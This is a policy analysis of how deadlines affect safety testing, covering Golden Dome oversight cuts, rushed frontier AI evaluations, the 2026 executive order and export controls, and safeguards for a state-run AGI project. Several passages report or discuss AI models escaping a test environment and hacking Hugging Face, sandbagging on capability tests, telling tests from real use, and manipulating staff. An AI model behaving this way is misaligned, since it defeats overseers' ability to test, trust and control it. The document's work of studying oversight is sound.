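| Programs under the office's oversight | 265 (2024) | 173 (2025) | |

Staff told GAO that they now had more programs, or programs in fields they did not know well. They also worried that the armed services could avoid some tests by using a faster purchasing route, which the law does not clearly place under the testing office. According to the Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren, the testing office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programs on that route in February 2026. In the Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren's *Lawmakers press Pentagon on cuts to oversight of key missile defense programs* (2025), two Democratic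 lawmakers complained that the programs the testing office dropped included space and missile defense projects possibly linked to Golden Dome.

GAO agreed that the cuts had streamlined some of the office's processes. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* notes that GAO identified a risk, not a known case of a faulty weapon reaching troops. But such a case might take years to discover, especially with fewer people looking for it.

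Golden Dome's first large tests focused on software and on the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). This focus is sensible because the stage due in 2028 mainly connects existing systems. The program's deputy director said in November that the command system had passed its tests "with flying colors", but DefenseScoop noted that details were hard to obtain. Lieutenant General Collins of the Missile Defense Agency told Congress that his agency leads both the integration of Golden Dome and its testing. An outside tester is more valuable because the agency is checking its own work.

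In November 2026 the Pentagon was keeping to its 2028 and 2035 dates for Golden Dome, but the program's funding was less certain. For the 2027 budget year, the Pentagon had requested only $398 million through the regular budget and $17.1 billion through a separate one-time bill. That month, senators in charge of defense spending wrote that this approach "threatens the success" of the program and proposed $9.4 billion more in regular funds. The White House then asked Congress to allow another $5 billion in spending under the stopgap budget, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome, Munitions Funding Protections Needed* (2026).

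Nobody outside the Pentagon can easily check the program's cost either. General Guetlein puts it at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over twenty years for a system that would do everything in Trump's original order. Much of the difference comes from the longer period and the larger system, but the Pentagon has refused to give the budget office the briefings it would need to price the actual plan.

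### Who should accept the risk?

All these measures give influence to unelected people, and many supporters of strong presidents object to that. Bush campaigned on missile defense and won, and Congress paid for it. A test director knows whether an interceptor works, but not how likely North Korea is to fire a missile or how much protection the country should want while it waits for something better. Delay is also a risk. Voters can remove a president who judges these things badly, but a tester who insists on another year of trials does not have to explain to the public why the country had no defense in the meantime.

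The usual proposal is to divide the decision between elected leaders, who choose the aim and decide how much risk to accept, and independent experts, who estimate the risk. If waiting would remove the risk, launching now makes sense only when the chance of failure multiplied by the harm from a failure is less than the harm from waiting. The experts estimate the chance of failure, and the leaders decide how bad a failure would be compared with waiting.

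Suppose a president considers a failure 100 times as bad as delaying the launch. Launching is worth it if the chance of failure is below 1%. If the engineers believe the chance is 2%, the president should wait. But if their managers persuade them to report 0.5%, he will launch, which is the wrong choice by his own values. Protecting the estimate from schedule pressure therefore gives an elected leader more control over the result.

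American law on weapons testing mostly separates reporting, which is the director's job, from deciding, which is the secretary's. Webb and Kennedy kept to the same division in their 1962 exchange about a landing in 1966, as did Griffin in 2006.

By this standard, Bush could have defended his decision in 2004. A president could reasonably think that five unproven interceptors were better than none, especially if they could also be used in later tests. The Missile Defense Agency's conduct is harder to defend. It predicted "with confidence" that the system would protect the country from a limited attack, although its tests had done little to show this, and the Pentagon then turned down the independent tests that could have given a better estimate.

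The division is imperfect. Whether two months of follow-up is enough for a vaccine depends both on medicine and on how one weighs rare side effects against deaths from the disease, so the FDA's scientists were making a value judgment as well as a scientific one. Experts can also build their own caution into an estimate without saying so. Publishing the reasons for a threshold helps with both problems, because elected leaders can then dispute the value judgments without disputing the data.

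Accepting a risk openly also requires that people outside can see it. By the end of July 2026, the Pentagon had removed all of the test office's unclassified annual reports from that office's website, according to Sen. Elizabeth Warren's office. Some test results have to stay secret, but these reports were already public. Voters cannot hold a president responsible for a risk they cannot learn about, so anyone who wants elected leaders to make these decisions has a strong reason to want the reports restored.

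### What a determined president can undo

| Device | What a president can do without Congress | What is harder to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Independent regulator | Replace its leaders or use another authority | Companies' need for public trust |
| Operational test law | Shrink the test office, or field weapons from the first batch | The ban on full production before a report to Congress |
| Safety panel | Ignore its advice | Warnings it has already published |
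| Separate technical authority | Overrule or reorganize it | Little, unless Congress puts it into law |
| Published threshold | Press for a weaker one | Public knowledge of the old one |
| Channel for dissent | Sideline the people who use it | Reports that must go to Congress |
| Launch window based on readiness | Announce a date | Almost nothing |

Technical authority inside an agency and readiness windows depend most on leaders' restraint, because the leaders who create them can abolish them. Both safeguards are still useful, since most schedule pressure comes from managers rather than a president. A separate technical authority might have prevented both shuttle accidents, neither of which required an order from the White House.

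The safeguards that best withstand pressure from a president require action by people he doesn't control. Vaccine companies had to apply before the FDA could authorize their vaccines, and Congress has to fund Golden Dome. In January 2026, congressional negotiators wrote that they had too little budget information to oversee the program, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants More Insight into Golden Dome Budget*. Their spending bill called for a master plan of flight, ground and cyber tests and for quarterly progress reports, according to MeriTalk. These demands are useful only if Congress is willing to withhold money when the plan or the reports are inadequate.

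The test office shows how much a legal guarantee depends on enforcement. Hegseth removed two thirds of the office's civilian positions without a change in the law. Congress responded in the defense law for 2026 by requiring the Pentagon to request enough money for the director to do the job. In August, the lawmakers who wrote to Hegseth said that GAO's audit showed the Pentagon was not meeting this requirement.

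Congress can also give presidents less reason to hurry. The compromise version of the same defense bill required the country to maintain "a next-generation missile defense shield". According to Payload, this meant a future president would need Congress's agreement to scrap it. A successor would have more trouble cancelling a program with a firm basis in law, so a president loses less by letting its tests run past the end of his term.

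## Deadlines and safety testing of frontier AI since 2024

Congress requires operational tests before the Pentagon can put a major weapon into full production, but it has no similar requirement for frontier AI. Companies decide how long to test a new model and when to release it. Since June 2026, the US government has also influenced these decisions through a voluntary review with a time limit and, in one case, an export control order that took two models off the market.

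### What testers do, and how long it takes

Pre-deployment testing means checking a model for dangerous abilities and behavior before anyone releases it or puts it to use. It usually has four parts:

- Automated tests. Software gives the model thousands of prepared questions and tasks and scores the results. This can take hours or days, or longer if each task has many steps.
- Expert elicitation. Specialists in fields such as hacking or biology try to get dangerous help out of the model, using better prompts, extra tools or extra training. This can take weeks.
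- Outside evaluation. Government institutes or independent groups run their own tests. They depend on the company for time and access, for example to a version without its safety filters.
- Fixes and retests. The company retrains the model or adds safeguards, then repeats earlier tests, because a change can cause new faults. Nobody knows beforehand how long this will take.

More computing power speeds up the automated tests, but it helps less with expert elicitation, which has no clear stopping point. A specialist who gets a model to break into a well-defended network has shown that the model has that ability. But if nobody manages it in a week, the model may be incapable of it, or the specialists may not have found the right approach.

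Outside evaluators are the most vulnerable to a fixed release date, because they need a nearly finished model to test. If training runs late and the date stays the same, they lose testing time, as the testers of HealthCare.gov did. They may have to test an earlier version and assume that the final one will behave similarly.

### Hurried tests at OpenAI

The best-known accounts of hurried testing concern OpenAI. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that employees had felt pressure to finish testing GPT-4o within a week so that it could launch that May. OpenAI had sent invitations to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. The company denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

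In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers of OpenAI's newest models had only days to test them. Testers had spent about six months on GPT-4, which came out in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were found only after two months of testing. OpenAI replied that it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, wrote that month that it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time and with simple tools, and that it expected the model to perform better with more effort from testers.

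Both newspapers relied on anonymous sources, and the comparison with GPT-4 is demanding because its testers had to invent many of their methods. But OpenAI's reply doesn't fully answer the criticism. Automation shortens the tests that were already quick, and a prepared list of questions would probably miss an ability that took people two months to find.

OpenAI's deadlines were commercial, not political. It presented GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests that it chose the date with Google in mind.

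The government had a small role in testing frontier AI in 2024. That year, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST, the federal standards agency, access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public results or cover every frontier company. The government has since become much more involved, but it may be telling the public less. According to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), the administration reportedly told NIST's AI testing center in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments of models.

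### Up to 30 days

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. The White House prepared an executive order on advanced AI, but President Trump delayed it, saying he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). A few weeks later he signed a slimmer version. An earlier draft would reportedly have given the government 90 days with each model, while some in the industry wanted 14.

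Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed on June 2, told officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Companies could use it to give the government access to "covered frontier models" for "up to 30 days" before they planned to release them to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic intelligence agency, uses classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones are covered. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

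Thirty days is a maximum, so a company could hand over its model a week before release and still take part. By contrast, the FDA set a minimum of two months of follow-up for Covid-19 vaccines, which no company could shorten. The 30 days are also counted back from a date the company chooses, so if training finishes late, the government loses testing time unless the company postpones its release. However, the period ends when trusted partners get the model, so officials may have extra weeks before the public gets it.

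The Congressional Research Service warned that the review might be too short to identify the risks. The official tests that decide whether a model is covered measure only cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon might not qualify for review.

### The restrictions of June 2026

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the administration used a much stronger power.

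| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department puts export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| June 13 | Anthropic suspends both models for all users |
| June 26 | Anthropic may release Mythos 5 to a restricted group; OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 as a limited preview |
| June 30 | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on Anthropic |
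| July 8 | Axios reports that GPT-5.6 has clearance for a broad launch |
| August 3 | A White House official confirms that the voluntary framework is final |

Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get US approval before foreign nationals could use either model. The restriction also covered foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew Anthropic could comply only by cutting off everyone's access. Lawfare describes this as the first time export controls were enforced on access to an AI model, because the January 2025 rule had covered model weights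 and Trump's officials had dropped it.

Officials did not give an end date. One told Axios, as quoted in Transformer, that the model had to stay "locked down" until the government's national security systems were better protected, perhaps in a few weeks. This was a readiness condition, but it concerned the government's own computers, and outsiders could not check whether officials had met it. The Commerce Department lifted the controls after 18 days, a short time to secure so many networks.

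In the letter lifting the controls, the department reserved the right to restore them "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter gave no criteria, according to *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, by the law firm Spencer Fane. Customers who relied on the models got no notice when the department imposed the controls and had no say in when it removed them.

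OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it first released the model to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that OpenAI could hardly refuse after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. Though the center is a left-leaning think tank that often criticizes Trump, it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. OpenAI presented the preview as part of its continuing work with the government. OpenAI's motive for agreeing is uncertain, but the request delayed the open launch by about two weeks.

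On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The disclosure came 13 days after the report that GPT-5.6 had clearance. Even a careful review before release can't cover what a company reveals afterwards, so officials need a way to reopen the review.

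### A framework that nobody outside can read

According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), officials finished the framework by its August 1 deadline, but the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the White House was about to discuss it with companies. The White House had still not published the framework when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it remained unclear which models the framework covered and whether companies could also share them with foreign governments.

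Meeting the 60-day deadline therefore proves little about the quality of the work. Officials have a better excuse for secrecy than the Energy Department had with its reactor rules, because publishing a hacking test would help companies train their models to pass it and might also help attackers. But that is an excuse for withholding the tests, not the timetable. De Mooy points out that the government has long published the technical limits in its export rules while keeping its methods of assessment classified.

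### When a test finds a problem on the last day

The order does not mention extensions, and De Mooy notes that the GPT-5.6 case did not establish when the allotted time starts, what justifies extending it or what happens when it runs out. These details matter because testers can find a flaw too late for anyone to fix it.

Suppose a model has one serious flaw, and testers have a 5% chance each day of finding it until they find it. Fixing the flaw takes seven days and retesting takes five, so the company can release a repaired model on time only if testers find the flaw at least 12 days before the testing window ends. In a window of W days, the chance of finding it at all is 1 − 0.95ᵂ, and the chance of finding it early enough is 1 − 0.95ᵂ⁻¹².

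| Window | Chance of finding the flaw | Chance of finding it in time to fix and retest |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 51% | 10% |
| 30 days | 79% | 60% |
| 90 days | 99% | 98% |

These rates are invented, and a real flaw might be much easier or harder to find. But fixing and retesting take the same time however short the window is, so a short window leaves disproportionately little time to find a flaw early enough to fix it and retest. With 14 days, the testers in this example would usually find the flaw too late, if they found it at all.

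If testers find a problem on day 30, the company can postpone the release, limit it to a few partners or go ahead. The government can ask for a delay, as it did with GPT-5.6, or use another legal power, as it did with Anthropic. Anyone who wants to wait will have to argue against a company that has already planned its launch, using a result that nobody has had time to confirm. Thiokol's engineers were in a similar position the night before Challenger's launch.

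De Mooy wants a maximum review period, after which a model would be released by default. To restrict it for longer, officials would have to name their legal authority and give written reasons. This would stop them from holding back a model indefinitely or favoring one company over its rivals. But it would also put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to wait, and a company could gain by answering testers' questions slowly.

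A rule for pausing the deadline would reduce the second problem. The FDA can extend its deadline by three months when a drug company submits major new data during a review. Officials could similarly stop the clock when testers report a serious flaw or when the company changes the model, and restart it once a repaired version arrives. To prevent indefinite delay, they would need to publish a definition of "serious" and limit the number of pauses.

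The harm from discovering a problem late also depends on how a company releases its model. Anthropic runs its models on computers it controls or rents, and it cut off every user within a day of the Commerce Department's order. No company could do that after publishing a model's weights, so a model released that way needs a longer testing window.

### No sign of an election date

No published account of these decisions links a model's release or restriction to the elections of November 3, 2026. The Center for American Progress, which accuses the administration of corruption and retaliation, had strong reason to report any evidence of such a link. It mentions the elections only when warning that officials could secretly give the Republican Party early access to a new model and deny it to the Democrats.

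The dates also have other explanations. The framework was due in August because the order allowed 60 days, and officials had lifted both sets of restrictions almost four months before the vote. An administration that wanted to avoid voters' anger about AI might still have preferred an autumn without AI controversies, but that is speculation. Because the government publishes neither its criteria nor its list of approved partners, outsiders would have trouble detecting any political motive.

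### The Genesis Mission's first year

On November 24, 2025, Trump ordered the Energy Department to start the Genesis Mission, which links the national laboratories' supercomputers and data with AI models to speed up research. Energy secretary Chris Wright compared it to the Manhattan Project and Apollo, according to AIP. The order, published in the Federal Register, set deadlines counted from the day of signing. They did not fall on an election or an anniversary, but nothing suggests that they came from an engineering estimate.

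The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, and by February it had identified 26. Other deadlines covered plans and inventories of computers, data and robotic laboratories. The most demanding deadline gave the energy secretary 270 days, until August 21, 2026, to "seek to demonstrate" an initial operating capability of the shared computing platform on at least one challenge. In February, Darío Gil, the mission's director, said his teams were on track, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026).

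Two events before August 21 could count as that demonstration:

- On June 24 the department's nuclear weapons agency, the NNSA (2026), announced Aires Tide, a test vehicle that its laboratories had designed with AI and dropped from 32,000 feet in May. The agency called it the "first tangible demonstration" of the platform, and 15 times cheaper than traditional manufacturing.
- On July 22 the department showed the platform itself at a meeting in Washington. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reported that the demonstration came after "several delays and false starts" and that it was a pre-recorded video, which disappointed some of the audience. The 278 research teams that had just won awards were still waiting for access.

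Neither Aires Tide nor the recording is strong evidence of a working system. Aires Tide used two supercomputers, Venado and El Capitan, that were older than the Genesis Mission, and a recording shows only what its makers choose to include. But the order required only an attempt on a single challenge, so the department can reasonably say it complied. As with the test reactors, officials had set a milestone that people could reach in the time allowed.

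The Genesis Mission has continued to produce visible results. For its first anniversary, the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) listed 297 research projects and a new supercomputer, Lux, that came online in less than a year. Progress toward the mission's main goal, to double the productivity and impact of American science within a decade, is much harder to measure, and the deadline falls well after Trump's term ends.

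Funding now constrains the Genesis Mission more than its deadlines do. Both houses of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would provide about $468 million for work on the mission, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Gil told Wilkinson that the mission was "a decade-long endeavor" and could not succeed on the intended scale unless Congress adopted it as its own.

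A late Genesis platform would annoy researchers but put few people in danger. The Pentagon's plans carry more risk, because soldiers may rely on the results in combat.

### Thirty days to deploy a new model

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War (2026). It set up seven "pace-setting projects", including one on drone swarms and another on AI agents that help plan and direct battles. Each project had to give a first demonstration by July 9 and report progress every month.

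Hegseth also wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. He listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove, and created a board that could waive any requirement not set by law. In his view, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that a model does not reliably do what its makers and users intend.

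Public accounts do not show whether all seven projects met the July deadline. The drone project held a demonstration in Florida in January, in which troops sent four drones, some of them armed, toward a column of inflatable tanks. It had scheduled another for June, according to the Potomac Officers Club. The January demonstration came too soon after the memo to show that the deadline sped anything up.

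There is a reasonable case for hurrying. Relying on an old model can also be dangerous, especially if an enemy has a better one, and soldiers who try a system early may find faults that laboratory tests miss. The developer has also normally done some testing before release. But a company tests mainly for ordinary customers, and a model that handles office work safely may still misread a battlefield report.

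The Pentagon's measures of success also encourage haste. Hegseth gave his AI office 30 days to define metrics for deployment speed and said they would become benchmarks across the department, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The strategy also calls for measures of use and "mission impact", but speed is the easiest to measure. The Pentagon's test office might have found faults that such measures miss, but it had already lost much of its staff.

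A presidential memorandum of June 5 partly balances this. It requires national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to the Congressional Research Service. It also tells agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. A manager can prove that staff have access to a model more easily than that the model is reliable or controllable.

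The Pentagon also takes part in the government's review of new models, which it wants in use within 30 days of release. The director of the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, decides which models the review should cover. If the department's testers found a serious flaw late in the review, their warning would go to officials who had already promised to deploy the model quickly.

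## A political date in a state-run AI project

The Pentagon depends on companies for its models, and those companies decide when training is finished. In a state-run AI project, a national government would direct the development of the most advanced AI. The project's leaders could set the deadline, pay for the work and decide whether the model was ready.

### The proposals so far

On November 19, 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is at least as good as people at every mental task. This was the first of ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The commission wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and to give the project's orders the Pentagon's top priority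 rating, so that suppliers would fill them first. The recommendation sets no target date and does not require testing. The commission asked only for a pace "consistent with the goal of U.S. AGI leadership", so the schedule depends on what rivals are doing.

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that industry would do the work under contract, as he said it had for Apollo and the original Manhattan Project. Asked about humans losing control of AGI, he replied that he would rather the US government had it than China's, and that people would have to confront the risks along the way. Obsolete's newsletter article *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* objected that the commission wanted a militarized race based on "threadbare evidence".

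Later designs address safety and other countries more fully. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership between companies and allied governments. The research group Forethought has explored an international project modeled on Intelsat, the organization through which governments jointly ran early communications satellites. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, sets out seven safeguards in case the US government centralizes development, without taking a position on whether it should.

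No government is publicly known to have adopted such a project by early December 2026, though one could be under way in secret, as the original Manhattan Project was. The Genesis Mission gives researchers shared computers and AI tools but does not take over the leading companies' work. In October, President Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), its job is to coordinate federal efforts, and the companies had just signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump had not said what powers the group would have. At the end of October, Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) was still arguing for a government takeover.

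### How a model differs from a rocket

Engineers can test a rocket's engines and capsule separately, years before a launch. An AI model's abilities come out of its training as a whole, so nobody can test the finished model until training is nearly over. Developers can test smaller or earlier versions, but Hastings-Woodhouse points out that new abilities can surprise even the people who built the model.

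A go/no-go decision just before release may also come too late. Thieves could steal a model's weights, or staff could misuse the model, while the developer is still using it internally. A powerful enough model might escape control before its training ends. One of the two OpenAI models that broke out of a closed test environment was an unreleased prototype.

Test results are also harder to trust for AI models than for hardware. An O-ring responds to cold in the same way whether or not an engineer is measuring it, but there is evidence that models can distinguish a test from real use. A model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

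Finally, fixes are themselves risky, so testers have to repeat earlier tests after each one. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a hasty patch can reinforce the behavior it was meant to remove, or lead to deception.

Testers can run thousands of copies of an AI model at once without risking a crew, and a developer that keeps the weights on its own computers can switch the model off. These advantages help most with faults that people already know to look for.

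### The chance of missing a flaw

As an illustration, suppose a finished model has one serious flaw, which testers would take four weeks to find on average. Suppose also that their chance of finding it at any moment doesn't depend on how long they have already searched. The chance that they still haven't found it after t weeks is then e^(−t/4).

| Weeks of testing | Chance of missing the flaw | Chance of missing at least one of three such flaws | Chance of missing one flaw that the model may be hiding |
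|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61% | 94% | 69% |
| 4 | 37% | 75% | 49% |
| 8 | 14% | 35% | 31% |
| 12 | 5% | 14% | 24% |

If training finishes late and cuts testing from eight weeks to two, the chance of missing the flaw rises from 14% to 61%. The last column assumes a 20% chance that the model hides the flaw from every test. Under that assumption, extra weeks cannot bring the chance of missing the flaw below 20%, so testers would need a different method, such as examining the model's inner workings.

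The same arithmetic shows how much a clean result should reassure officials. If they thought beforehand that the model had a 50% chance of containing the flaw, eight weeks of testing without finding it should lower their estimate to 12%, while two weeks should lower it only to 38%. In either case, a briefing could accurately report that "testers found no serious flaw."

The four-week average is invented, and the example leaves out the time needed to fix the flaw and retest, and any new flaws the fix creates. The rate of discovery might fall as testers run out of ideas or rise as they get to know the model. Testers could also start on earlier versions, which would help if those versions already had the flaw.

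### A fixed date or a fixed risk

Instead of waiting for the final tests, a project could do better by learning how to make models safe before it builds the dangerous ones. But nobody knows how long that takes. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) works out how this uncertainty affects a deadline. Gan models a lab that divides its computing among customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer.

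The numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A lab at full speed takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates software engineering to one that beats top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of control on the way. Gan then adds two promises, a cap on the danger in any month and a final date 12 months later than full speed would allow. The calculation goes as follows:

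1. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous per month as the cap allows.
2. Safety research therefore has to halve the danger about 5.8 times, since 2^5.8 is roughly 57.
3. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if all the computing goes to safety research, so the lab needs at least 17.2 months.
4. The lab has 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes (17.2/30), no plan can keep both promises.

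The deadline in this model is the time a rival would need to catch up, but the formula works for any date, including one set by an election. If a president wanted the final AI model within 24 months of the same starting point, safety research would have to be at least 72% as productive as assumed (17.2/24). The actual requirement would be higher because the lab also needs computing power to develop the AI model.

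The scenario's 75% is far above most estimates. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gives 5% to 10%, though the question was worded differently. Gan also shows that a lower figure leaves the required productivity unchanged if the cap falls in proportion. The more serious weakness is that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. If it reduces the danger less than a president assumed when naming a date, either the date slips or the risk goes up.

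In the scenario, if the lab develops at full speed, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, when models are strongest and improving fastest. One plan that keeps both promises uses the spare time at the start. The lab spends its first year entirely on safety research and then develops at the normal pace. The chance of catastrophe is then 8%, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as assumed. The plan resembles Flyvbjerg and Gardner's advice to "think slow, act fast" on large projects. It would be hard to persuade a president to accept it, because a quarter of a four-year term would pass without a stronger model.

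### A promise for the end of a term

The proposals do not tie a date to an election or a term of office, so any claim about how such a date might affect a project is an inference from other programs. For example, a president might promise, in the first spring of a four-year term, that the country will have AGI before the term ends.

The first problem would come with the announcement of the date. James Webb could persuade Kennedy's speechwriter to add two years to the Moon landing deadline because NASA had engineering estimates and a landing needed no breakthrough. Making AI that exceeds human intelligence behave as intended is an open research problem, and Hastings-Woodhouse thinks it may not be solvable within the next few years. The president's advisers would have no comparable estimate. Once the date was public, a pessimistic estimate might be as unwelcome as Disher and Tischler's was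 at NASA.

In the second year, managers would need results to show Congress, and contractors would want their contracts renewed. It is much easier to demonstrate that a model can design a drug or write a large program than that it will never do something dangerous, so safety researchers would probably find it harder to compete for computing time.

By the third year, training might be behind schedule. Managers could then use the unfinished model to help build its successor, an option no one had at NASA or CMS. To be much use, the model would need access to the project's code, data and computers, perhaps before testers had finished evaluating it. A deadline would probably do the most damage at this point. Managers would make the decision long before any launch, it would look like an internal staffing matter, and hardly anyone outside the project would know about it.

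In the last year, testers might report something worrying but unproven. For example, the new model might do worse than its predecessor on a hacking test, which could mean that it is safer or that it is deliberately underperforming. Engineers who had reason to worry but no proof lost the argument against launching Challenger, and these testers would be arguing against a president's promise. If the president's party then lost the election, officials who feared that the next president would cancel the project would have about eleven weeks to put the model into use before the inauguration.

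Experts have no agreed test for AGI, so the president could easily declare the goal met with a weaker model, or with a demonstration to a few officials in a secure building. This scope cut might be the safest way to keep the promise, as long as the model really was weaker. Most of the reactor startups were safe because of their low power, whereas a very capable model could still escape from a secure building or be obtained by people who would misuse it.

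### Pauses, safety cases and a board

Hastings-Woodhouse designed safeguards for a government project that expects to race other countries, so examining them is a fair way to judge which safeguards might also withstand a political deadline.

Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run. One designated colleague would carry out the instruction and stay away from the model while on duty in case it had learned to manipulate people. The person who asked for the halt might then have an hour to justify it in writing. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and a board would make the final decision. This procedure is based on Toyota's production line, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the line. The president could also order a halt, for example during a diplomatic crisis.

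This would have got the Thiokol engineers' warning past Marshall's managers, but it would do less to stop people from getting used to warning signs. Shuttle engineers came to accept damaged O-rings because earlier flights had landed safely, and AI researchers who have seen many odd results without any harm may stop pulling the cord. The design also makes it much easier to start a pause than to extend one, and a deadline would put pressure mostly on the senior people who decide whether to extend a pause.

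The second safeguard deals more directly with the burden of proof. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Technical teams would have to present one to the board at four kinds of checkpoint:

- before the main training run
- after it, before further training that refines the model
- before anyone uses the model inside the project
- before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power.

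The project would stop at each checkpoint unless a supermajority of the board voted to continue. The people who wanted to go ahead would have to prove their case, whereas Lund and Boisjoly complained that NASA had made them prove the booster would fail. The checkpoints also come early enough to catch a manager who wants to use an untested model.

But Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so pauses are likely and the rules would in effect delay AGI. If the board held to its standard, the president would probably miss the political deadline. The obvious way to avoid this would be to lower the standard, and the board's members would face pressure to do so because they set the acceptable level of risk.

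Their independence therefore matters a great deal. Congress would give the board its powers by law, and its members would be civilians who understand the technical risks. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing them in much the same way as members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at nuclear weapons sites. For that board, the president nominates up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. Unlike the nuclear board, which can only make recommendations, the AI board would have a veto.

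The size of the supermajority is left open. If it were four votes out of five, members of the president's party could not approve a risky step on their own. But a president can leave seats empty or try to remove members, and Trump fired Christopher Hanson from the NRC, whose members are appointed similarly. Congress could make these tactics less useful by requiring four votes to proceed, however many members were in office. It would also have to keep funding the board's staff, given what happened to the Pentagon's test office.

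Another safeguard would separate the people who track rival countries from the people who build the models. Several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that wrong assessments of German and Soviet progress had made the project less careful. If builders supplied the intelligence, they could exaggerate a rival's progress to justify hurrying. The separation would also help outsiders tell whether a deadline was driven by competition with China or by the president's term, which has been hard to do for Artemis.

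The design includes no control over the schedule. The board could refuse each step, but a president could announce a date without asking it. Congress could require the board to publish its own estimate, with the uncertainty stated, before the president announces a date. That wouldn't stop a determined president, but it would let everyone compare the promised date with the board's estimate.

### Would a private lab have more time?

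AI companies already face deadlines. OpenAI reportedly rushed its tests of GPT-4o into a single week for commercial reasons. Leading companies release new models several times a year, so a political deadline at the end of a four-year term might give testers more time than they get now. A state project would also not need to sell anything, so it could keep testing a model for months without losing customers.

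The best argument for a single project is that it might have no close rival. Anthropic's safety policy has allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less careful developer gets ahead. A government in control of all American development could set one threshold for pausing, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes, and no domestic rival would gain by ignoring it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a companion to Gan's paper, models a race in which labs run a 75% risk of catastrophe, compared with 4.1% if they coordinate. If the race continued but every lab had to spend a quarter of its computing on safety, the risk would fall only to 53.6%.

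Those figures depend on the same assumptions about danger as Gan's other paper. They also support coordination, which doesn't require a state-run project, since a rule that bound every private lab could remove much of the same pressure.

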